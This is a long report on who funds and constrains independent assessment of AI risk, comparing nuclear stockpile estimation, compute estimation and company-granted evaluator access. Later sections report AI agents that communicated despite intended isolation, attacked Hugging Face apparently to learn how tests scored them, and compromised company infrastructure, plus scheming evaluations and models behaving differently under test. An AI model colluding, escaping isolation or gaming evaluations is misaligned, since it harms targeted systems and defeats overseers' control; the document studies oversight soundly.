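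Many of the mathematicians had not known that OpenAI funded the work. A contractor to Epoch raised this online in January 2025, and it emerged that OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Carina Hong, then a doctoral student at Stanford, said that six major contributors had told her they had not known about this exclusive access, and that most were not sure they would have taken part if they had.

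Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that the contract had prevented Epoch from naming OpenAI until around the launch of o3. He admitted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. OpenAI had promised not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, thought OpenAI's score was genuine but said Epoch could not vouch for it until Epoch had run its own test.

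Epoch then published the terms. OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and could see all the solutions except 50, which Epoch would withhold. Epoch also promised to tell future contributors more clearly, from the start, who was paying and who would have access.

Holding back the solutions to 50 problems makes it possible to check whether a company has trained its model on the 250 solutions it was given, since the model should then do better on those 250 problems than on the 50. But if a model solves a quarter of the problems, the standard error on the 50 is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 50), or about 6 percentage points. Allowing for chance in the other 250 as well, the gap would have to exceed about 13 points to be good evidence of cheating. The check would detect a company that had copied the answers wholesale but could easily miss one that had gained a slight advantage.

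When OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, Epoch tested it, and it scored about 10%. The earlier figure was not necessarily false, because OpenAI had used more computing power in December, the released model was a different version, and the set of problems had changed. But by then the funder's figure had been public for four months, and nobody outside OpenAI had been able to check it.

OpenAI's payment for the benchmark did harm through secrecy and privileged access, but it did not make the problems easier, and the benchmark became widely used. An AI company that pays for a test of its own products can prepare for it, which a drug company sponsoring a trial can't do in quite the same way.

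### Who pays AI's other assessors

METR, which assessed the risk of rogue AI agents inside four companies, does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it does accept free access to their models and free computing credits. Refusing payment removes the most obvious incentive to please the companies. But METR can't do its job without access to the models, and a company can withdraw that access.

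METR depends on donors. It told them in its *Progress Report* (2025) that each of its three main lines of work could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026. Its staff also helped write AEF-1, a standard on the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations.

Relying on donations creates a different incentive, because charities that work on catastrophic risk find it easier to raise money when the risk looks serious. In its next report to supporters, METR called its study of the four companies "the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risks from AI development to date". But it also told them that, outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power, which an organisation exaggerating for its donors would probably have left out.

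AI safety groups have few large donors. The biggest has been Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until late 2025, which mainly gives away the money of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has also been Epoch's main funder. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic and later moved his stake into a non-profit so that he would not profit from it. Another major donor, Jaan Tallinn, was one of the engineers who built Skype. He led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021.

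In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding, through a non-profit called Horizon, fellows who worked on AI in Congress and federal agencies. Some of the people it interviewed thought the fellows would steer officials towards speculative disasters and away from present harms. Others suspected that strict rules on frontier AI would help the leading companies, including Anthropic, by keeping out competitors. Horizon replied that it did not tell its fellows which policies to support.

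The donors' financial interest is real, but it is not obvious which findings would serve it. A report that frontier models are dangerous might lead to rules that burden Anthropic's smaller rivals, or it might lead a government to shut down Anthropic's best models, as happened in June 2026. The donors' sincere beliefs are probably a stronger influence. Most of them started giving because they thought advanced AI might be catastrophic, and they naturally fund people who take that possibility seriously. A panel funded entirely by them could be completely honest and still have few members who think the danger is remote.

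Academic AI research also has close ties to the industry. Bommasani, who wants the research conference NeurIPS to lead the search for scientific consensus on AI policy, acknowledges its "extensive funding dependence" on AI companies and the industry's large presence among its leaders and attendees. Bommasani thinks the conference can manage this much as it handles conflicts of interest in peer review. Those rules prevent reviewers from judging their colleagues' papers and assign someone else instead. They would be harder to apply to a statement on how strictly to regulate frontier models, for example, because so many of the experts, and the conference itself, have a stake in the answer.

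### Governments as funders

Public funders have interests too. The US National Science Foundation, a major funder of American research, adopted a directive in 2025 that ended grants on misinformation and diversity, among other subjects. The agency told researchers that their work "no longer effectuates program goals or Agency priorities", according to Minding the Campus' *Judge Allows Trump’s NSF Directive to Stand During Legal Challenge* (2025). Sixteen states sued, and in August a judge left the directive in force while the case continued.

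In September, a judge declined to halt the cancellation of more than 1,600 National Science Foundation grants worth over $1 billion (Lakhani, 2025, *Judge allows Trump to cut more than $1bn in National Science Foundation*). The Supreme Court had already allowed the administration to stop paying roughly 800 health research grants during an appeal (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, *High court OKs pause of $800 million in NIH grants*).

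Elected governments are entitled to set research priorities, and they do it more openly than most foundations. But those priorities will affect what the public learns about misinformation without any official having to alter a finding. The IPIE, which synthesises published research on the subject, will have less research to work with, even though foundations fund the panel itself.

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Most of the secretariat for Bengio's report works there, and the report's next full edition also dropped bias. Nothing public suggests that ministers asked for this, and it was reasonable to leave the subject to other assessments. Still, many readers would have been suspicious if a company had paid for the secretariat and the report had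 then dropped a topic the company had lost interest in.

Governments also have to pay for what a panel recommends. *The path for medical associations to sponsor trustworthy guidelines* lists health-care funders as a possible source of bias because they worry about the cost of new treatments. A finance ministry that hopes AI will raise growth has a similar reason to prefer a reassuring report.

### How well the safeguards work

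An endowment gives a panel the most freedom after the gift, because the panel never has to ask for the money again. Stanford's AI100 is funded this way. But at a typical payout of 4% a year, a panel that spent $5 million annually would need a $125 million endowment. The founding donor also tends to set the purpose permanently, and the legal terms can remain binding after the donor falls into disrepute. The National Academies froze their Sackler funds in 2019 but couldn't return them because of legal restrictions and the donors' unwillingness to take the money back. In April 2024 they had to ask a court for permission to remove the Sackler name and use the money for something else (National Academies, *NAS Seeks Court’s Relief to Rename and Repurpose Sackler Funds*, 2024).

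Pooling is cheaper. Several donors pay into one fund and a board decides what to study, so no donor buys a particular report. It works badly if one donor supplies most of the pool, since the board will know whose renewal matters. A cap on each donor's share deals with that. One way to measure the effect is the effective number of donors,

*N* = 1 / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + …),

where each *s* is one donor's share of the budget. A panel that gets 60% from one foundation and 10% from each of four others has five donors on paper but an effective number of only 2.5. With a cap of 20% and five equal donors, the number is 5. If three of those five made their money from the same AI company, however, it would be more honest to count them as one, which brings the number down to about 2.3. A cap would do little for AI panels unless they also found donors from outside the present circle.

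Disclosure takes little effort, but it depends on people being truthful and on readers knowing how to use the information. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* cites a review in which 32% of guideline authors had undisclosed financial conflicts. *Reporting of conflicts of interest and of sponsorship of guidelines in anaesthesiology* points out that even an accurate declaration often fails to explain how the conflict could have affected the recommendations. Disclosure also has to come early enough for people to act on it. The FrontierMath mathematicians needed to know about OpenAI's involvement before they wrote the problems, when they could still have refused.

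Keeping donors and people with conflicts away from the writing is more demanding and probably does more good. The usual advice for medical guidelines is to exclude members with conflicts where possible, choose a chair who has none, take no direct funding from industry and give sponsors no say over the content. The Academies' removal of four panellists in 2016 is encouraging, although it took a senator's letter. AI has a smaller pool of experts, and many of the best informed own shares in the companies they would be judging. A panel could take evidence from these people and ask them to correct errors without letting them write or vote on its conclusions.

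None of these rules would have stopped the Pain Care Forum, which influenced the panel's question through Congress before the panel existed. To guard against that, a panel could publish the questions it rejected, along with its reasons and who proposed each one. Readers could then see whether the rejected questions would all have been awkward for the same donor.

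## How much can a panel learn about secret programmes from outside?

Outside experts can often estimate how much material a secret programme has made, but they learn much less about what happens inside its buildings. Nuclear weapons provide the best test of this, because independent analysts spent decades estimating secret quantities and the US government later published some of the true figures. An AI panel without access to companies could similarly estimate the number of chips and the size of data centres, but it would have little evidence about a model that only its developer had used.

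The International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM) estimates stocks of plutonium and highly enriched uranium, the key ingredients of nuclear weapons. It began in 2006 as a group of arms-control experts hosted by Princeton University. By 2010 it had members from 17 countries, including China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) puts the world total at the start of 2025 at about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium. International inspectors monitor only about 8 tonnes of the uranium. A few governments have declared their military stocks, and the panel has to estimate the rest.

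### From a reactor's heat to a stock of plutonium

Countries make plutonium by running uranium fuel in a reactor. As uranium atoms split, they release heat and neutrons, and some of the neutrons turn other uranium atoms into plutonium. The amount of plutonium therefore depends on the amount of heat. The type of reactor China used makes about 0.9 kilograms of plutonium per gigawatt-day, which is the energy from one gigawatt of heat over a day. Anyone who knows a reactor's power and how long it ran can estimate how much plutonium it made without seeing the plutonium.

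IPFM's *China's Fissile Material Production and Stockpile* applies this to China's two military reactors, at Jiuquan and Guangyuan. Chinese publications reveal when each reactor started, when it reached its design power and roughly when it closed. The report puts the design power at 600 megawatts of heat and assumes that in a normal year the reactor ran for 80% of the time, or about 288 days. One such year would produce

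0.6 gigawatts × 288 days × 0.9 kilograms ≈ 156 kilograms of plutonium.

The report builds up the total year by year. It allows for accidents at Jiuquan in the late 1960s, a 103-day shutdown for repairs in 1974, output increases of 20% and 30% by the end of the 1970s, and an output cut of about half in the 1980s. It then subtracts the plutonium China did not make because the reactors were producing tritium (a gas that increases a warhead's power), and the plutonium China lost or used.

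| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Heat from Jiuquan | 2,200 gigawatt-days |
| Heat from Guangyuan | 1,600 gigawatt-days |
| Plutonium, if the reactors made nothing else | 3.4 tonnes |
| Reduction for tritium production | 0.12 to 0.24 tonnes |
| Losses in processing, at 5% | 0.16 tonnes |
| Used in about 38 nuclear tests, at 5 kilograms each | 0.2 tonnes |
| Remaining stock | 2.9 ± 0.6 tonnes |

Most of the uncertainty comes from the 1980s, because no public document gives the size of the cut in production. If the cut was between 25% and 75%, the total could be up to 560 kilograms higher or lower. The loss rate is also a guess, based on Russian and American experience. At 4 kilograms per warhead, a margin of 600 kilograms either way is enough for 150 warheads.

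### Purchases, photographs and remarks by officials

Highly enriched uranium is harder to estimate because an enrichment plant's output depends on its equipment, which is indoors. For India's plant at Rattehalli, IPFM's *Global Fissile Material Report 2010* combined officials' statements about successive generations of centrifuges with an analysis of the programme's purchases that David Albright and Susan Basu had done at a research institute in Washington. The report checked this against satellite photographs, which show two halls of about 3,150 square metres each. At the usual one centrifuge per square metre, the halls could together hold up to 6,300. India tested the reactor for its nuclear submarine in about 2000, so the panel also inferred that the plant had made enough uranium to fuel it by then.

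Officials sometimes reveal a total by accident. In 1993 Russia's atomic energy minister said that the 500 tonnes of weapon-grade uranium his country was selling was around 40% of its reserves. That implies a total of about 1,250 tonnes, which is consistent with IPFM's separate estimate of Soviet production.

According to SIPRI's *Characteristics of HEU and Plutonium*, American intelligence agencies estimated Soviet plutonium production during the Cold War by measuring krypton-85 in the air. Dissolving reactor fuel to extract its plutonium releases this gas. The agencies subtracted what they thought other countries had released and attributed the remainder to the Soviet Union. The method misses plutonium in unprocessed fuel, and analysts also need to know roughly how the reactors ran.

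The margins in IPFM's 2010 report show how much the quality of the evidence varies.

| Country and material | Estimated stock in 2010 | Margin | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, enriched uranium | 770 ± 120 tonnes | 16% | No declaration of total production |
| France, military enriched uranium | 26 ± 6 tonnes | 23% | Almost nothing public about the plant's capacity |
| China, enriched uranium | 16 ± 4 tonnes | 25% | Capacity and operating history of two plants |
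| China, plutonium | 1.8 ± 0.5 tonnes | 28% | Power of the two reactors |
| Pakistan, enriched uranium | 2.6 ± 1 tonnes | 38% | Number and capacity of enrichment plants |
| India, enriched uranium | 1.3 ± 0.5 tonnes | 38% | Growth of the Rattehalli plant |

Even a small percentage margin can represent many warheads. At IPFM's figure of 20 kilograms per warhead, the 120-tonne margin for Russia would be enough for 6,000.

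### Checking the estimates against official figures

On 3 May 2010 the U.S. government's *Increasing Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* revealed that the stockpile had held 5,113 warheads on 30 September 2009. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists and Robert Norris had been publishing estimates of the total for years. Kristensen noted in *United States Discloses Size of Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* that the federation's February 2009 estimate was only 87 warheads off. The error was less than 2%. In *U.S. nuclear forces, 2010*, Norris and Kristensen (2010) called the official figure "very close" to their own.

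Outside analysts had some official help. In 2004 the government announced that it would cut the 2001 stockpile "nearly in half", and in December 2007 it said it had done so. Half of the declassified 2001 figure of 10,526 is 5,263, so an analyst with a good estimate for 2001 could get close to the 2009 figure by following public announcements. The disclosure left out retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. The government would say only that there were "several thousand" of these, so Kristensen's estimate of about 9,600 warheads in total remained untested.

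Estimates for earlier years were less accurate, but still good. SIPRI's study from the 1990s estimated that the stockpile peaked at around 33,000 in the mid-1960s. The government's figure is a peak of 31,255 in 1967, so the estimate was about 6% too high.

In the 1990s the US government declared that its production reactors had made 103.4 tonnes of plutonium, including 90.5 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium. Two groups of outside analysts had estimated production in the 1980s from the government's published figures for the reactors' heat output. One of those analysts was the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel, later a co-chair of IPFM. Von Hippel (2011) compared the heat data with the declaration in *Consistency Tests for the Declarations of U.S. Fissile-Material Production* and found them "reasonably consistent". The original eight reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, had made about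 0.9 tonnes of plutonium per terawatt-day of heat, about 3% more than the 0.87 tonnes calculated from reactor physics.

The reactors at Savannah River, in South Carolina, made only 0.57 tonnes of plutonium per terawatt-day because they were also producing tritium. An analyst who did not know about the tritium would have overestimated their plutonium output by about 50%. The physics was reliable, but outsiders also needed to know what the reactors were used for.

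Official figures can also be inaccurate. American records showed 2.8 tonnes more plutonium than measurements of the actual stocks, mostly because measurement was poor in the early decades. The government also reported that 3.4 tonnes had gone into waste. The Institute for Policy Studies' *Plutonium Wastes from the US Nuclear Weapons Complex* later gave a preliminary estimate of 12.7 tonnes, based on the government's waste data. Britain found that many of its early records no longer existed. Panels and governments can sometimes find errors in each other's figures.

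### Mistakes about China and doubts about Israel

IPFM's estimate of 2.9 tonnes for China's stock replaced its 2010 estimate of 1.8 tonnes, which had a range of 1.3 to 2.3. The earlier estimate was lower because the panel thought each reactor had a design power of only 250 megawatts.

Several clues had supported that figure. Satellite photographs showed six cooling towers at Jiuquan, each about 30 metres across at the top, which suggested a reactor of between 70 and 660 megawatts. Soviet engineers had helped with the design, and Soviet reactors of the period suggested 200 to 300 megawatts. China had also started building a back-up plant inside a mountain at Fuling, which the panel understood would have three 80-megawatt reactors, or 240 megawatts in total. New Chinese sources later showed that the Fuling plant was to have a single 600-megawatt reactor, with the same number of fuel channels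 as two large Soviet reactors. They also indicated that Jiuquan and Guangyuan had the same design power as each other, which the panel now puts at 600 megawatts.

The wide range estimated from the cooling towers had included 600 megawatts, but the panel mistakenly narrowed it using clues that happened to agree. Because the same assumption applied to both reactors, the error affected the whole total, and the published margin was too small to cover it. Zhang (2017), who made both estimates, gives the earlier margin as 0.7 tonnes in *The History of Plutonium Production in China*, but even that would not extend the earlier range to 2.9 tonnes.

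The new figure could be wrong too, since China has never declared its stock. *China's Stockpile of Military Plutonium* (Zhang 2011) reports that most earlier independent estimates ranged from 2.1 to 6.6 tonnes. A later review, *China's Historical Plutonium Production*, compared Zhang's 2017 estimate with one by two other analysts and found that their methods and results differed widely.

Israel is even harder to assess from outside. It does not admit to having a nuclear weapons programme, and a US law restricts the sale of detailed satellite pictures of the country. Most of what outsiders know about production at its Dimona site comes from Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who worked there until 1985 and later gave his notes and about 60 photographs to a British newspaper. Israel then imprisoned him.

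Vanunu reported that the site extracted 36 kilograms of plutonium a year. IPFM calculated that the reactor produced 0.96 grams per megawatt-day, so to make that much in 270 days of operation a year, it would have needed a power of about 140 megawatts. Its original specification was about 26 megawatts. Some analysts have doubted that its power rose so much, because satellite photographs from 1971 and 2002 show the same two cooling towers. IPFM estimated total production by 2010 at 800 ± 125 kilograms. This range excludes a scenario that IPFM considered highly unlikely, in which the power never exceeded 40 megawatts and the total was only 465 kilograms.

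Vanunu also said that Dimona was enriching uranium, but he had not been allowed into that part of the site. IPFM found no independent evidence that this work had gone beyond research, and made no estimate.

### Counting computation instead of plutonium

AI companies also need large physical inputs, and Epoch AI, the non-profit whose FrontierMath test OpenAI funded, estimates them in much the same way. Its best-known figures are for *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations a computer performs to create a model. If the hardware is known, the calculation resembles the one for a reactor:

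compute = number of chips × time × top speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved.

Alternatively, analysts can estimate training compute from the size of the model and its training text. The number of operations is roughly 6 × parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) × tokens (words or parts of words in the training text).

Meta published enough detail about Llama 3.1, released in 2024, to check two ways of estimating how much computation went into training it. The largest version has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, the same figure Meta reported. Meta also reported about 30.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, which has a top speed of roughly 989 trillion operations per second. If the chips achieved 40% of that speed, they performed 4.4 × 10²⁵ operations, about 16% more. This agreement confirms only the arithmetic,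 because outsiders did not have to guess the size of the model or the number of chips, as they must when a company keeps those secret.

OpenAI published neither for GPT-4 in 2023. Epoch's estimate of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations relies on press reports and leaks, and OpenAI has not published a figure to check it against. Epoch grades its estimates by precision. It expects the best to be within a factor of three of the truth nine times out of ten, and the most speculative within a factor of about thirty. Even a factor of three is a much wider margin than IPFM's. Where there is almost no information about how a company trained a model, Epoch has sometimes inferred the compute from the model's test scores, so the resulting figure isn't independent evidence of what the model can do.

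The formula based on tokens has also become less reliable, because companies now do more of their training by having a model attempt problems and rewarding good answers. Generating those attempts takes computation that is not included in the count of training text.

The number of AI chips in the world is easier to estimate because the largest seller, Nvidia, is a listed company. Epoch divides Nvidia's reported data-centre revenue by estimated prices for each type of chip, using reports from analysts and suppliers to work out the mix. In January 2026 it estimated that the world's AI chips were equivalent to more than 15 million H100s. The total is more reliable than the estimate for any one company, since cloud providers rent chips to several AI developers and do not usually disclose how many each one uses.

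Epoch's analysts study data centres using satellite photographs, building permits and company announcements. They count the cooling units on and around each building, estimate how much heat the units can remove, and infer the electrical power of the chips inside. When Epoch published this work in November 2025, it warned that the true cooling capacity could be between half and twice its estimate. That range is much narrower than the tenfold range for each of Jiuquan's towers, partly because permits often give a second figure. But photographs of cooling units do not show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

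### How much the companies disclose

Nuclear analysts did best when a government had released some of the data. Researchers at Stanford and other universities produce the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much information AI companies release about their main models. It scores each company on 100 indicators covering training data, computing power, testing, effects on users and other topics.

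In the December 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, 13 companies scored an average of about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. The fall partly reflects a harder test, because the researchers had changed many of the indicators, but some companies did become less open. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies were especially secretive about their training data, their training compute and how people use their models. Ten companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, disclosed none of the information the index sought on environmental impact. That information included energy use, which would have helped outsiders check their estimates of computing power.

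A panel can use the index to see where it will have to rely on estimates. A high score does not mean that a company's disclosures are true or that the company is safe, since it could openly describe poor safeguards.

### What leaves few traces

A panel that knew exactly how much compute a company had used to train a model would still not know what the model could do. The relationship between compute and ability depends on companies' methods, which keep improving and are often secret, whereas anybody can study the physics that determines how much plutonium a reactor makes per unit of heat. In 2024 researchers at Epoch and MIT estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14. At the central estimate, a company whose private methods were a year ahead would match a rival using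 2.8 times as much compute (1.8 to 5.3 times across the plausible range). A panel can use compute estimates to judge which companies may be able to train a frontier model, but not whether such a model could help somebody make a biological weapon.

A model's behaviour during training is harder still to study from outside. If it learns to cheat on its tasks or to behave differently when it recognises a test, the evidence is in logs on the company's computers. By contrast, the graphite in an old nuclear reactor retains a record of the neutrons that passed through it, so inspectors who obtain samples decades later can estimate how much plutonium the reactor made. A company that deletes its logs and early versions of a model leaves no comparable record.

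Outsiders also cannot see most of a company's internal safeguards. They can read its safety policy and, once a model is on sale, try to get round the model's restrictions. But they cannot see whether staff read the alerts from a monitoring system, or how many AI agents are working inside the company with permission to change its code. Neither requires a new building or an unusual purchase that outsiders might notice.

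IPFM reached a similar conclusion about nuclear disarmament. It argued that inspectors could never reconstruct all of a large country's past production, since an error of even 1% for the United States or Russia would equal hundreds of warheads. Any agreement would therefore also have to rely on insiders willing to report violations. An AI panel would need insiders for more basic questions, such as what an unreleased model can do, unless the companies gave its members access.

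## What happens when companies let outside assessors in?

Outside assessors learn much more when a company gives them access, but the company usually decides what they can look at and can stop them from publishing some of their evidence. In 2026 the leading AI developers gave outsiders access to unreleased models and internal records. The assessors could not set all the terms of that access, but they won the right to publish them. Academics who studied Facebook a few years earlier had worked under similar conditions, and they ran into problems that honesty on both sides could not prevent.

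### Facebook, Instagram and the 2020 election

Before the 2020 US presidential election, Facebook (now Meta) invited academics to study how Facebook and Instagram affected voters. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the outside team and recruited 15 other academics. Meta covered the costs of the research but did not pay the academics. The researchers registered their hypotheses and methods in advance so that nobody could change them after seeing the results. The academics had the final say over the papers' text, and Meta could object only on legal or privacy grounds.

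This access allowed experiments that no outsider could have run alone. In one, some users saw posts in chronological order for about three months instead of in the order set by Meta's algorithm. They spent less time on the platforms and saw more political posts, but their political attitudes barely changed. In another, with about 23,000 Facebook users, the researchers showed some of them about a third fewer posts from like-minded sources and found no measurable effect on polarisation. *Science* and *Nature* published the first four papers in July 2023.

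Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison followed the project from the inside as its independent observer. In an article in *Science* that accompanied the papers, he called the arrangement "independence by permission". He thought the research was rigorous and trustworthy but did not want it to become a model for work between companies and academics. Meta had chosen the subject, and its researchers helped to design the studies. Only Meta's staff could handle users' raw data, so the academics relied on them to explain how the systems worked and what data existed, and could not ask for data sets they didn't know the company kept.

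A later dispute showed that an experiment's results can depend on what the company is doing at the time. In 2024, also in *Science*, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Meta had introduced emergency measures against election misinformation while the chronological-feed experiment was running. They estimated that users' exposure to misinformation fell by at least 24%. The experiment had therefore compared the chronological feed with an algorithm temporarily changed to show less misinformation. Its results could be accurate for the feeds people saw in late 2020 but a poor guide to the effects of Meta's ordinary algorithm.

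An earlier project, Social Science One, had a more basic problem, because the data Facebook supplied was incomplete. Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford launched the project in 2018 to give academics access to Facebook's data, with money from charitable foundations instead of the company. In 2020, after long delays over privacy, Facebook released a large data set on the web links its users shared. In 2021 Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino noticed that the figures did not match a report Facebook had published. Facebook then admitted that it had left out about half of its American users, those whose political leanings it could not detect, and apologised for what it called a technical error.

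For more than a year, researchers had been studying political information with data that left out many of the people least interested in politics. Independent funding could not have prevented this, because the data were already wrong when the researchers received them. Giglietto caught the error only because Facebook had published something to compare the data with.

### Testing a model just before release

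AI companies' usual arrangement with outsiders was narrower than Meta's. A company gave assessors access to a nearly finished version of a model shortly before release and described the results in a system card, a document about the model's abilities and risks. Apollo Research tests for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers to pursue goals they did not intend. Its *Scheming research* lists 16 assessments that appeared in system cards between August 2024 and July 2026, of which 12 were for OpenAI, 3 for Anthropic and 1 for Meta.

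The company also controlled what the public read. OpenAI said in its reply in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that evaluators needed its approval to publish details of their pre-release tests. It included extracts from their reports in its system cards and had the final say over what the cards contained. Evaluators could publish freely only if they tested the released model on their own, as anyone could. They could also decline to give a verdict, as Apollo did for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

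A bigger weakness in this arrangement became clear in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, dated 9 July, said Apollo had found no evidence that the model posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models. Two days later, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally began attacking Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol played a minor part, but OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to a research prototype that the company never intended to release, so no pre-release test would have covered it.

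In September 2026, Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* that outsiders need to see much more of a model's development. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before anyone else can use it. Others depend on the company's procedures, which an outsider cannot examine with access only to the finished model.

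### How METR assessed four companies at once

METR's Frontier Risk Report assessed companies instead of individual models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their best internal models and private information about how their staff used AI, how they monitored it and how fast it was improving. METR also drew on a separate exercise, suggested by a member of Anthropic's staff, in which one of its researchers spent several weeks working inside Anthropic.

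METR then wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. A week before publication, METR sent all four companies a draft as a courtesy and made minor edits in response to their comments, but they had no right to approve the text. METR considers this a meaningful improvement because earlier agreements required it to submit some reports for approval.

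This much access let METR put an upper limit on the danger as well as describe it. METR judged that the agents inside these companies could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation, or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. That judgement depends on how well a company could investigate its own systems, so nobody could have reached it by testing a public model.

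The companies kept considerable power over the result. Each had a *redaction right*, a contractual power to remove information from an outside assessor's published report. Each could also leave the exercise silently, for any reason, before approving its disclosures. METR offered the silent exit partly because it needs good relations with the companies, and it contested relatively few redactions for the same reason.

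A silent exit can make an industry look safer than it is. Suppose one company in five has a serious problem, and half of those companies leave before publication while all the others stay. Among the companies that remain, only one in nine has a serious problem. Readers can't correct for this because they don't know how many companies left. Silent exits may not have mattered in 2026, when four of the largest developers stayed to the end, but they would matter more if METR's process became routine and companies learned when to leave.

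METR's report begins with a statement that the companies removed nothing important to the conclusions, apart from redactions marked in the text. If a company had insisted on hiding something important, METR could have qualified the statement, and readers would have known that something was missing. This gives a company less reason to hide a damaging fact. But METR decides what counts as important, and it acknowledges that this is subjective. The companies did remove some interesting supporting details that METR did not think serious enough to mention individually.

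METR wrote that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. It wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and to the public.

### Six days at OpenAI

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI invited three outsiders to study what its agents had done. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack.

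The investigators were originally going to visit for only two days, at the end of July. OpenAI invited them back in early August, after they asked how it compiled the data, and again in mid-August to give them a fuller set of transcripts. The extra visits improved the report. Until the third visit, the investigators had mistaken the name of a leading agent for a phase in one of the agents' projects.

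The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had been communicating with one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem to have wanted information about how an automated test would score their work. OpenAI's report drew on this investigation, but the investigators did not see the report before it came out and did not check its claims.

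OpenAI restricted the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, and the investigators focused on the last week of that period. The agreed scope covered seven questions and excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the quality of OpenAI's response.

Critics thought the investigation was far too limited. Three people had a few days to examine one of the most serious AI incidents so far, and they could not investigate whether it was part of a wider pattern or how the agents had come to behave this way. They also had no access to the prototype behind most of the activity. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers could not use it either. Some critics objected to calling the work independent when OpenAI could redact the report and decide whether to invite the same people next time. They wanted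 something closer to an air crash investigation, where investigators have legal powers. Others pointed out that OpenAI had twice given the investigators more data, and that without the investigators the public would have had only the company's account.

The short visits also limited how much the investigators could check for themselves. The agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Looking at each for ten seconds would take 194 hours, more than the 180 hours that three people would work in six ten-hour days. There were also about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. The investigators therefore delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. Most of these agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident.

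OpenAI agreed from the start that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. To protect its intellectual property, it allowed them to quote only 30 passages of the agents' reasoning. Their private report to the company had contained more than 100, so they paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made changes in response.

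METR also said that, while drafting the report, it worried that a company might see the result and decide not to invite outsiders after a future incident. This affected some of its decisions about wording and redactions, though it stands by its conclusions. The concern was reasonable, since a harsh report that ended outside investigations could leave the public worse informed. But an assessor with a legal right of entry would not have to weigh future access against candour.

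### The promise of employee-like access

News of the attack prompted a more ambitious idea, the *embedded evaluator*. This is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with some of the access its employees have. Anthropic pledged to set up such a programme. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same and give independent evaluators "employee-like access", according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

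Later that month OpenAI published its principles for outside assessments. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that one principle was that the company should have time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. Computer security researchers often accept a similar delay so that criminals can't exploit a flaw before the owner repairs it. That reasoning is less persuasive for a finding that a model tends to deceive its developers, because criminals would have little use for that finding. A delay would also lengthen the evidence lag for any panel waiting to cite the work.

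Apollo Research welcomed the pledges, but its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that they could achieve very little if evaluators lacked the access or resources they needed, or if companies ignored the evaluators' findings when making decisions.

On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce for four considerably different assessments. It offered each group some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what the assessment needed.

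Apollo Research planned to send six people for four months. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes what they will study: whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' control, whether testing can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether it would be visible in a model's reasoning. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. METR can set its own priorities within the agreed access and has reached a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitoring.

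Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will spend six weeks reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour in its models. The findings of Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

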